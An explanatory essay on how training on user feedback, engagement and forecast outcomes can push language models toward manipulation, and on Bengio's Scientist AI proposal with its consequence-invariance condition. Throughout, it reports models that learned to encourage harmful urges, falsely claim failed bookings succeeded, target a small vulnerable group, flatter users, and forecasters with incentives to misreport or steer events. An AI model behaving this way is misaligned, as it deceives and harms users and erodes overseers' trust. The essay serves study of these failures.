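Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied ratings as a reward. Testing this on real people would have been costly and ethically doubtful, so other language models played the users. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped rising:

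1. The current model talks with simulated users, who rate the conversations.
2. The researchers keep the best and worst conversations and label them thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. A training method called KTO makes the thumbs-up answers more probable and the thumbs-down answers less probable.
4. The updated model goes back to step 1.

In one setting, users wanted support for a harmful urge, such as drug use. In another, they asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging the urges and claiming that the bookings had gone through. It also told users less about the drawbacks of risky steps they were unsure about, such as starting to smoke, and strongly agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme.

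The researchers had set up the simulated users to reward such answers, so it is not very surprising that training moved the model toward them. A more informative result comes from a version of the first setting in which only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The model recognized those users by details of their background and learned to encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

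A made-up example shows why even a tiny group of users is enough to reward a model for treating them differently. Suppose 98% of users give honest advice a thumbs-up 70% of the time and encouragement 10% of the time. The other 2% approve of honest advice 30% of the time and encouragement 90% of the time. Honest advice for everyone gets an approval rate of 69.2%, and encouragement for everyone gets 11.6%. Honest advice for the 98% and encouragement for the 2% gets 70.4%, which is only 1.2 percentage points better than honest advice for everyone. But in a conversation with one of the 2%, encouragement raises the chance of approval by 60 points. If the group were a hundred times smaller, the gain in each of those conversations would be the same, though the model would have fewer of them.

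Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in safety training data did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of traveling, which seems harder to detect. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original model on standard tests of toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

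Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on an answer, and they do so about once in a thousand answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model on a million labeled answers to predict hearts. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, weighting predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. Hearts rose by 9.7% at the moderate weight and 28% at the highest, or about 97 and 280 more per million answers on top of the usual 1,000.

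The version with the highest weight also used "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users often leave a heart as they end a chat, so in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model had learned P(heart | "bye"), and training then used this as if it were P(heart | do("bye")).

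### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see the problem, and that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

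OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the GPT‑4o update that made the model sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post reports an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

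User reactions also influenced the decision to release. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reactions, which it later called "the wrong call". Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarizes a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to the model, but the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. According to The Decoder, which also draws on the Times, daily and weekly return rates had become the main measure of success.

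OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Weighting long-term satisfaction might reduce flattery, but when a reward covers months of use, a model has more opportunity to earn it by changing what a person wants. Williams and colleagues trained models on conversations of up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns. But training at that length was unstable, and they expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective.

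### Keeping the version that people use most

Meta has also described a project whose stated goal was usage itself. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report on 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They measured engagement by how regularly people used the characters over a week (breadth) and by how much the active users did (depth). Nobody can calculate the slope of engagement with respect to a network's parameters, so the team estimated it by trial, much as a policy gradient does:

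1. Release a version and collect its conversations.
2. Have annotators choose the more engaging of two replies, and train a reward model on their choices.
3. Train new candidates to get high scores from the reward model.
4. Pick the best saved version using offline tests.
5. Compare it with the current version in a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic for each.

Predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or leave a thumbs-up also helped select training examples. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the baseline in both breadth (by up to 8.8%) and depth (by up to 19.4%). Using prompts from the latest model's own traffic, which depends on its policy, added 10.6% in depth compared with using earlier versions' traffic.

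Version 12 was the exception. Its breadth barely changed and its depth fell by 2.9%, although the reward model had scored its answers higher 70.7% of the time on user conversations. On internal conversations, the rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had overfitted the reward model, and they now treat any rate above 65% as a warning sign.

The A/B test had shown that a model scored better with the reward model than with people. Such tests are therefore useful to the developer, but they also tie the process more closely to its effects on users than a reward model alone would.

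Even with engagement as the target, the characters got better at following their instructions, breaking them in 5.8% of cases by version 8, down from 26.6% in version 2. But a measure of use can't show whether someone values a conversation or merely finds it hard to stop.

Users can influence which model stays in service even without a test. According to Fortune (2026), fans of GPT-4o had already saved it from retirement once when OpenAI set a new retirement date of February 13, 2026. The attachment that had kept it in service was an effect of its own answers. By OpenAI's count, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day.

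### Feedback that a frozen model reads

Freezing a language model's parameters after training may not prevent all of this, because its answers also depend on its context, the text it reads before answering. That text can include the results of its earlier outputs.

Suppose a frozen model takes over the supervisor's announcements, with even odds on worlds A and B and instructions to prevent runs. It announces "safe", because warning is better only if the probability of world A is below 1/6. A colleague then overrides it and warns three banks, and the log shows no run after any of the warnings. The model's probability for world A falls to 0.34, then 0.21, then 0.12, and it starts issuing warnings. If a run had followed the first warning, it would have continued to announce "safe". The effects of the warnings therefore determine what the model does next, even though its weights are fixed.

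The log is only evidence, and the preference comes from the instruction to prevent runs. If the supervisor asked only for probabilities, each new log entry would just update the posterior.

Developers use this channel deliberately. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes methods in which a language model reads a record of an attempt, comments on it and revises the instructions for the next one. It reports that one of these methods, GEPA, outperforms reinforcement learning in some settings without changing any weights. A developer who keeps the instructions that led to better results is selecting text, rather than parameters, by its consequences.

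A model that reads about its failure can become more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models as agents that call software tools. When the transcript contained a failed call and its error message, all six became more likely to repeat that exact call. Their most probable output matched the failed call token for token in 19% of cases, up from 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the call's presence in the transcript, regardless of the message after it. This is probably because language models learn from text, where a phrase that has appeared once often appears again. The models' behavior depended on the outcome, or at least on the record of it, but not because they were pursuing a better one.

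Memory features can carry feedback from one conversation to the next. OpenAI found that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it in general.

### Forecasters that train on real events

A reward can also come from real events that the model has no way to influence. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and another 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles. For each question, the model read headlines from before a certain date and gave a probability p that the event would happen. The reward was

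−(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The squared error without the minus sign is the Brier score, so lower Brier scores are better. On 1,265 later questions, a combination of seven of the model's answers scored 0.190. The model had scored 0.215 before this training, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and the market price scored 0.151.

A proper score was not enough to produce sensible probabilities. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a standard training method, draws several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. With this method, 39.3% of the forecasts fell in the bottom or top tenth of the scale. The model gave a probability of zero that Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference.

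Dividing by the standard deviation explains much of this. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1, and the model has drawn the forecasts 0 and 0.1. Nine times out of ten the event doesn't happen and 0 scores better by 0.01; when it does happen, 0.1 scores better by 0.19. On average 0.1 scores better, as it should. But the division gives both margins the same weight, so training favors 0, which scores better more often. When Turtel and colleagues dropped the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%.

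The training events had already happened when the model forecast them, so its target is consequence-independent, like that of the forecaster trained with REINFORCE on the old bank records.

Later forecasting models gather their own evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) gave some models a tool for reading Wikipedia revisions. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), the model searches for information with market prices hidden, and the reward is 1 − (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is the outcome. This rewards searches that improve the forecast, so the model learns to act to get better information. That is a limited kind of agency, but the training gives the model no reason to prefer one outcome of the event to another.

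*FutureWorld* (2026) goes further by training on questions that are still open, so the event comes after the forecast. The forecast could affect the outcome only if it reached someone able to change it. The evaluation prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) explains the scoring rule and instructs the model to maximize its score. This is harmless if nobody acts on the answers, but if people did, a capable model could follow that instruction by making the event easier to predict.

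### How many readers it takes

Like other strictly proper scores, the Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast leaves the event's probability unchanged, a condition stated in the proof that *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, gives for it. To see how quickly readers can break that condition, suppose a bank's risk of a run is 0.1 + sp after a published forecast of p, where s is the sensitivity from performative prediction. The expected Brier score is then lowest at

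p = (0.1 − s/2) / (1 − 2s)

while the self-consistent forecast is 0.1/(1 − s). Suppose also that s is 0.6 when every depositor reads the forecast, and shrinks in proportion to the share who do.

| Depositors who read the forecast | Self-consistent forecast | Forecast with the best expected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1% | 0.101 | 0.098 |
| 10% | 0.106 | 0.080 |
| One third | 0.125 | 0 |

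With a third of depositors reading, the forecaster scores best by announcing that there is no risk, when the risk is 10%.

Any readership creates some incentive to misreport, but a small incentive is hard to learn from. Suppose a developer publishes self-consistent forecasts for one group of banks and best-scoring forecasts for another. With 1% readership, each group would need more than three billion banks before the difference in average score matched the typical difference due to chance. With 10% readership, about 300,000 banks per group would be enough. That is more than the 110,000 questions in Turtel and colleagues' training set but within reach of a large online service.

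The training method also affects whether a model gets credit for changing the outcome it forecasts. GRPO scores several forecasts of the same event against the same outcome. If the developer publishes one of them and it calms depositors, the others are scored against the same calmer outcome, so subtracting the group's average score removes nearly all the credit for causing it. Plain REINFORCE would keep that credit, as would selecting whole models by the accuracy of their published forecasts.

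Betting can also influence people, because a large bet moves the market price, which others read as a forecast. Turtel and colleagues only simulated their bets. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, note that another forecaster trained on outcomes had not yet been tested with real money.

For many events, who reads a forecast matters more than how many people read it. One of Turtel and colleagues' test questions was about the temperature in London, which no reader can change. But whether Trump says "Ukraine" 20 times is up to him, so a forecast could change the answer even if he were its only reader.

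## The Scientist AI proposal and consequence-invariance, 2025 to 2026

A/B tests, training on ratings and selection by realized accuracy all let the effects of a model's outputs determine which outputs become more common. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed a system, Scientist AI, whose training would use none of these methods. They set out the idea in February 2025, added a rule about training in March 2026 and turned that rule into a mathematical condition in July 2026.

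### Removing goals from the design

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the means of affecting the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. They claim that a system needs all three to pose a risk of escaping human control. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the affordances by having the system output only probabilities, and aims to leave out goals entirely.

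They argue that Scientist AI would have no goals, first because training with log likelihood involves no preference between outcomes. They say the same of language models trained only on human text, but grant that such a model can act like an agent when its prompt describes a goal, because it continues the text as a person with that goal would. They also argue that a system needs a lasting internal state to keep track of a goal, so Scientist AI would carry nothing over from one question to the next.

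This argument describes a system that has reached its target. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider the training that leads there. They argue that a randomly initialized network has no coherent goals, because pursuing a goal in a complex world takes many coordinated choices that chance is unlikely to produce. The ideal scientist at the end of training has no goals either, but the network could acquire one along the way. To prevent this, they propose consequence invariance, which requires every training update to be the same whatever preferences one might have about the effects of the predictions. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning and training on the system's expected future performance.

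The July 2026 paper breaks it down into requirements on the data, the objective, the treatment of published forecasts and the symmetry of training.

### One correct answer to each question

If a newspaper writes that a bank is insolvent, the training data record only that the newspaper wrote this, with the source and date. Whether the bank is insolvent is an unobserved variable, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability. Bengio and colleagues call this way of recording data contextualization. It is intended to make the Predictor explain what people write instead of imitating them, so that it does not absorb their goals. The experiment with stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs suggests that models can absorb such goals from text.

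The Predictor's training objective, J, must then be zero for the posterior and positive for every other set of answers. For the single question of how likely a bank run is, the KL divergence from the posterior meets this requirement:

J(q) = 0.10 ln(0.10/q) + 0.90 ln(0.90/(1 − q))

This is 0 at q = 0.10, 0.021 at q = 0.05 and 0.025 at q = 0.18. The classifier that counts every run double fails the requirement because its objective is lowest at about q = 0.18.

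The uniqueness of J's minimum matters because ordinary training often leaves more than one answer open. Two networks can fit the 1,000 old bank records equally well and still disagree about the effect of a warning, with one giving a run a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.02. Something other than log loss on those records then decides which one the developer gets. The posterior averages over both possibilities, which gave 0.26 at even odds, and a network that reached the minimum of J would have to give that average.

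No network matches the posterior exactly, and two imperfect Predictors can be equally far from it in different ways, so the paper also restricts how training may choose between them. The objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing among saved versions must not contain any signal that rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a Predictor for the consequences of releasing its answers. The ban covers predicted and desired consequences as well as actual ones. It would exclude a reward model that estimates how users will react, even if the model never interacts with a user during training. It would also exclude the copying step that made simulated news recommenders change their audiences.

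Training may still penalize the Predictor for giving the wrong probability of a run after a warning, but not for issuing a warning that leads to one.

### Publishing as an intervention

To predict the effect of its own forecasts, the Predictor has to answer questions that mention them. Fornasiere and colleagues put the question in roughly this form: if you were to answer q, what would the probability of the event be? The July paper writes it as

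Q(y | x, do(published forecast = q))

where Q is the Predictor, x the context and y the event. This separates two numbers that an ordinary public forecaster has to merge. One is the published forecast q, which the question supplies, and the other is the Predictor's answer.

The newspaper's AI, whose published forecast p leads to a run with probability f(p), scored best by exaggerating the risk. The Predictor instead estimates the probability of a run given a fixed published forecast q. Its average log loss is lowest when it answers f(q), which is about 0.48 when q is 0.5, and it can't lower the loss by changing q. This removes the part of the slope described earlier that came from changing the outcome, leaving only the part that corrects the forecast.

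Training can also involve simulated chains of events in which one of the Predictor's forecasts influences what happens next. Bengio and colleagues require that no signal flow back through the published forecast into the Predictor. Training can then correct the Predictor's account of what follows from a forecast, but it can't adjust the forecast to make those events easier to predict.

The Predictor still has to learn how people respond to forecasts. The paper suggests generating interventional questions from sampled causal models, setting up small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the dataset. Fornasiere and colleagues describe evaluating such hypothetical answers accurately as an open problem. If no similar forecast has ever been published, the answer depends heavily on the prior.

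### Keeping forecasts from bending beliefs

Even with the published forecast held fixed, questions about the future could distort beliefs about the past. Bengio and colleagues propose splitting the objective in two:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

Q_past contains the Predictor's explanations of the fixed dataset Dₙ, and Q_future contains its answers about what comes next. The stop-gradient operator sg makes the training algorithm treat the expression in brackets as a constant.

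In the bank example, let w be the Predictor's probability of world A, where warnings cause panic, and let r be its probability of a run after a warning. The two are consistent when r = 0.02 + 0.48w. Suppose w is 0.5, as the old records imply, but r is 0.10 instead of 0.26. A penalty of (r − 0.02 − 0.48w)² has a slope of −0.32 with respect to r and +0.15 with respect to w, so ordinary training would raise r and lower w. The Predictor would become more confident that warnings are harmless because its forecast had been too low, without any new evidence about depositors. With the stop-gradient, w stays at 0.5 and r rises to 0.26.

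The construction assumes that the same mechanisms produce past and future events, so it would mislead the Predictor if depositors began to react to warnings in an entirely new way. Bengio and colleagues describe the construction as one sufficient way to satisfy the ban on consequence signals, and say they have not analyzed whether it also satisfies the formal symmetry condition.

### The Scaffold chooses what to publish

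The Predictor can now supply a table of the probability of a run for each possible published forecast. In the example with two correct answers, the entries are 0.2 for any published forecast below 0.3 and 0.97 for the rest. The table is unique, and no entry has to equal the published forecast it is paired with. The choice between the two answers comes up only when someone has to publish a number, and Bengio and colleagues give that job to the Scaffold.

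The Scaffold looks for a self-consistent forecast, one that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(published forecast = q))

Here 0.2 and 0.97 both qualify. The March overview and the July paper suggest different ways to choose between them. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing in a way that ignores consequences, such as by picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria and allow the Scaffold to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm.

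If "commits the least" means closest to even odds, both rules select 0.2 over 0.97. They select different forecasts in the variant where a low forecast reduces the risk to 0.01, which makes the self-consistent forecasts 0.01 and 0.97. The harm rule then selects 0.01, but the rule that ignores consequences selects 0.97, which is closer to even odds and would cause nearly every bank to fail.

According to the July paper, when no forecast is self-consistent, the Scaffold can publish one that comes close. But the closest forecast can lead to harm. In the earlier example, where a published risk of 0.3 triggers a rescue, a forecast just under 0.3 is about 0.20 too low, while a forecast of 0.3 is 0.25 too high. Minimizing the error therefore means publishing a forecast that doesn't trigger the rescue. A Scaffold that prioritized preventing harm would publish 0.3 anyway. Either choice affects whether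 the rescue happens, but in this design a person can read the rule the Scaffold uses to choose.

The Scaffold also contains a guardrail that can withhold an answer. It compares two estimates from the Predictor:

excess risk = logit P(harm | publish q) − logit P(harm | publish nothing)

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). If the harm is a run and the risk without a forecast is 0.2, publishing 0.97 has an excess of 3.48 + 1.39, or about 4.9, while publishing 0.2 has an excess of zero. The designers set a threshold, and the Scaffold returns "no prediction" if the excess reaches it. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%, estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, and the Scaffold withholds it.

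The Scaffold is therefore designed to choose outputs for their effects. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the complete system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not. The guardrail relies on the Predictor's estimates of harm, so it offers little protection if the Predictor consistently underestimates harm.

### Relabeling the future

The ban on consequence signals is a rule about training code. Bengio and colleagues also wanted a property they could state mathematically, and they chose a symmetry. If the evidence gives no reason to treat two futures differently, a system with no preferences over outcomes should give the same answers after their labels are swapped. A system that has such preferences treats the two futures differently anyway.

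Suppose two banks, North and South, have identical histories, and the prior gives these probabilities once that history is known:

| Future | Probability | After swapping the banks' futures |
|---|---|---|
| Both suffer a run | 0.02 | Unchanged |
| Only North suffers a run | 0.08 | Only South suffers a run |
| Only South suffers a run | 0.08 | Only North suffers a run |
| Neither suffers a run | 0.82 | Unchanged |

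The swap preserves every probability. If the second row were 0.08 and the third 0.05, the swap would change some probabilities, and the condition would not constrain how the two banks are treated.

In general, let a world be a complete description of what happens, including the chance events behind it. The past includes the dataset, everything that could have caused the records in it, and the causal models themselves. The published forecasts belong to the future. An admissible relabeling σ has three properties:

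1. It matches every possible world with exactly one world, and no two worlds with the same one.
2. It leaves the past of every world unchanged.
3. It leaves every prior probability unchanged, so that P₀(σE) = P₀(E) for any event E.

Write σQ for the predictor that answers each question as Q answers the relabeled question. Consequence-invariance then has a version for each level of the design:

- A predictor is consequence-invariant if Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x) for every admissible σ, whenever its set of permitted questions includes both.
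- An objective is consequence-invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q).
- A training process is consequence-invariant if the chance of moving from one predictor to another equals the chance of moving between their relabeled versions.

In the two-bank example, the first version means that the Predictor gives North and South the same probability of a run. Bengio and colleagues don't require this of a network in training, because it starts out random and makes lopsided errors. They require the second and third versions instead, so that training does not add a preference.

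### Why the posterior passes

The posterior has the symmetry exactly. The proof uses only the definition of conditional probability and the properties of σ. Write Pₙ for the posterior and ∧ for "and":

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy | σx, Dₙ)

= P₀(σy | σx, σDₙ)

= P₀(σ(x ∧ y ∧ Dₙ)) / P₀(σ(x ∧ Dₙ))

= P₀(x ∧ y ∧ Dₙ) / P₀(x ∧ Dₙ)

= P₀(y | x, Dₙ) = Pₙ(y | x)

The second line holds because the data belong to the past, which σ leaves alone. The third writes the conditional probability as a ratio, and the fourth uses the fact that σ preserves prior probabilities. (The July text has P₀(y | x) as the final term. This looks like a misprint, since it would be the probability before any data.)

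Bengio and colleagues also argue that an objective that rewards preferred futures can't be invariant. Suppose a loss rises when a Predictor's forecasts lead to a run at North but is unaffected by runs at South. If two Predictors are equally accurate, but one causes a run at North and the other a run at South, the loss is lower for the second. After the banks trade places, it is lower for the first. An invariant loss would give each Predictor the same value before and after the swap, so it could not be lower for either.

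A loss that penalized runs at both banks equally would be unchanged by this swap, since the total number of runs stays the same. The paper's reply is that the admissible relabelings include much finer ones than exchanging two banks. It models the chance events behind the future as fair coin flips, so that at the finest level all futures are equally probable, and some reshuffling of the flips maps a rewarded future to an unrewarded one. The paper presents this as an argument, not a theorem, and leaves the exact relationship between the ban on signals and the formal symmetry to future work.

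### A random walk that forecasts can push

In the paper's main example, a marker on a number line moves one step left or right at each tick. Someone publishes a forecast q of the probability that the next step goes right. Any forecast from 0.25 to 0.75 comes true, because the actual probability becomes q, and more extreme forecasts have the same effect as the nearest end of that range. (The printed rule gives a step to the right the probability 1 − q, but the paper's claim that all these forecasts are self-consistent requires q.) Accuracy can't single out one forecast, so whoever chooses the forecasts can steer the marker. The symmetry prevents this kind of steering.

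Assume that the prior treats all published forecasts as equally probable. One admissible relabeling is a mirror. It flips the chance events and replaces every published q with 1 − q, so that each step to the right becomes a step to the left. Let z be the marker's position. An invariant Predictor must satisfy

Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

Its forecasts at opposite values must be equally far from 0.5, in opposite directions. If its forecast is 0.7 at +3, it must be 0.3 at −3, and it must be 0.5 at 0.

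To steer the marker to +5, a Predictor would have to push it right from both +3 and −3, with a forecast such as 0.7 at each position. The mirror condition rules this out. An invariant Predictor that draws the marker to +5 from the right half of the line also draws it to −5 from the left half, so a marker starting at 0 is equally likely to end up on either side.

The mirror doesn't protect against a goal in the middle. A Predictor could forecast 0.75 whenever the marker is left of 0, 0.25 whenever it is right of 0, and 0.5 at 0. This passes the test but steers the marker strongly. In the long run, the marker would spend about 93% of its time within two steps of 0, while an unsteered marker is typically about ten steps away after 100 ticks.

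A second example removes the special position. The line becomes a circle of, say, 12 positions, and a random offset shifts the marker after the Predictor is deployed. Because every starting position is now equally probable, relabelings can rotate the circle, and an invariant Predictor must give the same forecast at every position. The Predictor could still push the marker steadily clockwise, but it couldn't hold the marker at any position.

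### Where the condition is weak

The steering toward 0 is one case of a general limit. The symmetry protects against a goal only if some admissible relabeling turns that goal into a different one and the Predictor's permitted questions can describe the new goal. Bengio and colleagues call the second condition a critical caveat but do not analyze it.

The classifier with double weight on runs shows why the question set matters. Suppose the causal model settles that exactly one future in ten brings a run. The futures can then be divided into ten equally probable groups, one of which contains all the runs, and relabelings can swap the groups. If the Predictor can answer questions about all ten, invariance requires the same answer for each. Provided the answers add up to 1, each must be 0.10, so the inflated forecast of 0.18 violates invariance. If the only permitted questions are "run" and "no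 run", nothing can be swapped, and 0.18 satisfies invariance. Whether the 2025 paper's example of a preference violates the 2026 definition therefore depends on the question set. Only the requirement that J be lowest at the posterior excludes it in both cases.

The condition also depends on the prior. Suppose the prior for the random walk had assigned probability 1 to the published forecast always being 0.75. The mirror would then no longer preserve the prior, and the posterior would be 0.75 at every position. Publishing it would move the marker about 50 steps to the right in 100 ticks, and the Predictor would still be consequence-invariant. According to the paper, any definition satisfied by the posterior must depend on the prior in this way. The paper therefore calls for a broad prior that favors short descriptions and a dataset that nobody has selected to steer the result, though testing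 for the symmetry does not show whether either requirement is met.

If the past already determines a future event, no admissible relabeling changes the event, so the condition does not constrain it. The condition still covers events that the Predictor could bring about through its own forecasts, since those count as part of the future.

A Predictor that answers 0.5 to every question is perfectly invariant, and useless. Invariance alone is therefore no evidence of honesty or accuracy.

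The property is hard to test. To show that a trained system violates it, one must find a relabeling that moves the relevant events and preserves their probabilities under an enormous prior that nobody can compute. Bengio and colleagues describe the property as a specification more than a practical test, and say that they may want to relax the requirement on training. Nobody knows whether gradient descent on a large network comes close to satisfying the property.

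### The safety theorem

The main result of the July paper, Theorem 5.26, concerns imperfect Predictors that further training has not yet corrected. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. The probabilities come from the posterior, so a hazard that the data don't reveal would not count.

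The theorem groups Predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss and compares two stages, the random initial networks and the networks at some point in training. It states that

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at initialization. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band.

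The proof takes a weighted average across bands. Suppose training ends in one band 40% of the time and in another 60%. In the first, one initial Predictor in a million is dangerous, and in the second, one in ten million. If training makes dangerous Predictors at most 1,000 times as common within a band, the total probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most 0.4 × 0.001 + 0.6 × 0.0001, or 0.00046. The theorem's simpler bound uses the worse band for everything and gives 0.001. With a factor of a million instead of 1,000, the simpler bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

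The result therefore depends on the two quantities, and the theorem estimates neither. The authors argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that has to misjudge 100 critical turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small mainly because the errors are treated as independent. If a single false belief about how vulnerable people talk caused all 10,000 errors, the probability would be roughly that of the one belief. In an appendix, the authors concede a related point in geometric terms, that the rarity can vanish if harmful errors line up with directions in which many Predictors of equal loss differ.

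Consequence-invariance is used to justify the assumption about C_bad. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, and uses it as a multiplier. Bengio and colleagues expect it to be small because invariant training has no signal that points toward dangerous Predictors. But training can favor them by accident. Suppose one Predictor in 10,000 within a band has some unusual feature that the optimizer happens to favor, and one in 200 of those is dangerous. If nearly all training runs end with that feature, the dangerous share rises to one in 200. If the initial share was one in a million, that is a 5,000-fold increase, even though training never referred to consequences. Bengio and colleagues accept that invariance does not rule out such correlations, and give them a separate term in the appendix.

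A weaker result does not depend on the assumption about C_bad. As the Predictor approaches the posterior, the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior itself. This makes the system safe only if the posterior's guarded answers are safe over a whole deployment, and many individually acceptable releases could together cause harm.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the release that accompanied the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The paper offers proofs and arguments, and proposes tests for later. Researchers could train many Predictors, group them into bands by loss, and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not establish it. Researchers could also check whether features that the optimizer responds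 to, such as gradient size, predict which Predictors in a band are dangerous.

### From one dataset to the next

These conditions apply to a single training run on a fixed dataset. Once the Predictor is in use, its forecasts affect events, and Bengio and colleagues allow records of those events into the dataset for a later run. The sequence of runs can therefore form a feedback loop even if each run meets every condition.

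Scientist AI handles the simplest version of this loop better than ordinary retraining does. When the supervisor's forecast of 0.10 raised the rate of bank runs to 0.16, a forecaster that retrained on the new frequency drifted toward 0.25. If the new records include the forecast that depositors had read, Scientist AI should instead learn that the risk is 0.10 without a forecast and 0.16 after a forecast of 0.10. The recorded forecast serves the same purpose as the label on the coin predictor's own draws.

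The protection works only if the records are complete. Suppose 1,000 new cases enter the dataset with 160 runs and no mention of the forecast. Pooling them with the 1,000 old cases, which had 100 runs, gives a rate of 0.13. This would be a correct posterior for the incomplete file, and publishing it would raise the next year's rate to about 0.18. News stories that repeat the Predictor's forecast without naming it as their source could cause a similar error, because they would look like independent claims.

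The Scaffold also affects which evidence gets collected. With even odds on worlds A and B, the Predictor puts the risk of a run at 0.26 after a warning and 0.10 without one, an excess of 1.15 in log-odds. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block every warning. There would then be no data on what happens after a warning, so the odds would stay even however often the Predictor was retrained. In world B, where a warning cuts the risk to 0.02, this would lead to about 80 avoidable runs for every 1,000 banks. The system averages over competing theories and does not look for an experiment to decide between them. Fornasiere and colleagues regard this lack of drive to settle such questions as a safety feature.

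Training does not reward a Predictor for influencing its successor's data in either case. Bengio and colleagues make this point about attempts to manipulate future datasets, and it holds within a run. But the developer's choices could reintroduce such a reward. Suppose she retrains every year, and changes the prior, the contextualization or the network design only after a bad year. Over many years, this keeps the designs whose forecasts had good effects. It resembles the copying step in population-based training, but is much slower and has far fewer candidates.

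The paper's introduction rules out letting deployment outcomes shape the selection of future Predictors, but the formal requirement covers only the objective, the updates and the choice of saved versions within a training process. Developers may use outcomes as evidence in the next run, but not as a reason to choose one Predictor over another. A developer who learns that her system's forecasts preceded a wave of bank runs will find that distinction hard to maintain, since she would be negligent to change nothing.

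## Does a consequence-independent target make a predictor non-agentic? The debate to 2026

Even if the developer holds to that distinction, so that the effects of past forecasts never influence which Predictor she gets, critics of Scientist AI doubt that the Predictor would be non-agentic. They disagree with Bengio's group partly about how such a system would behave and partly about what an agent is.

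### What counts as an agent

Researchers have never settled on a definition of "agent". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 complaint that the word "defies attempts to produce a single universally accepted definition". Their weak notion of agency covers systems that work autonomously, interact with other agents, respond to their surroundings and take initiative toward goals. Their stronger notion adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation. A forecaster that only answers questions lacks the initiative that even the weak notion requires. But neither list of properties shows how to tell whether a system has a goal.

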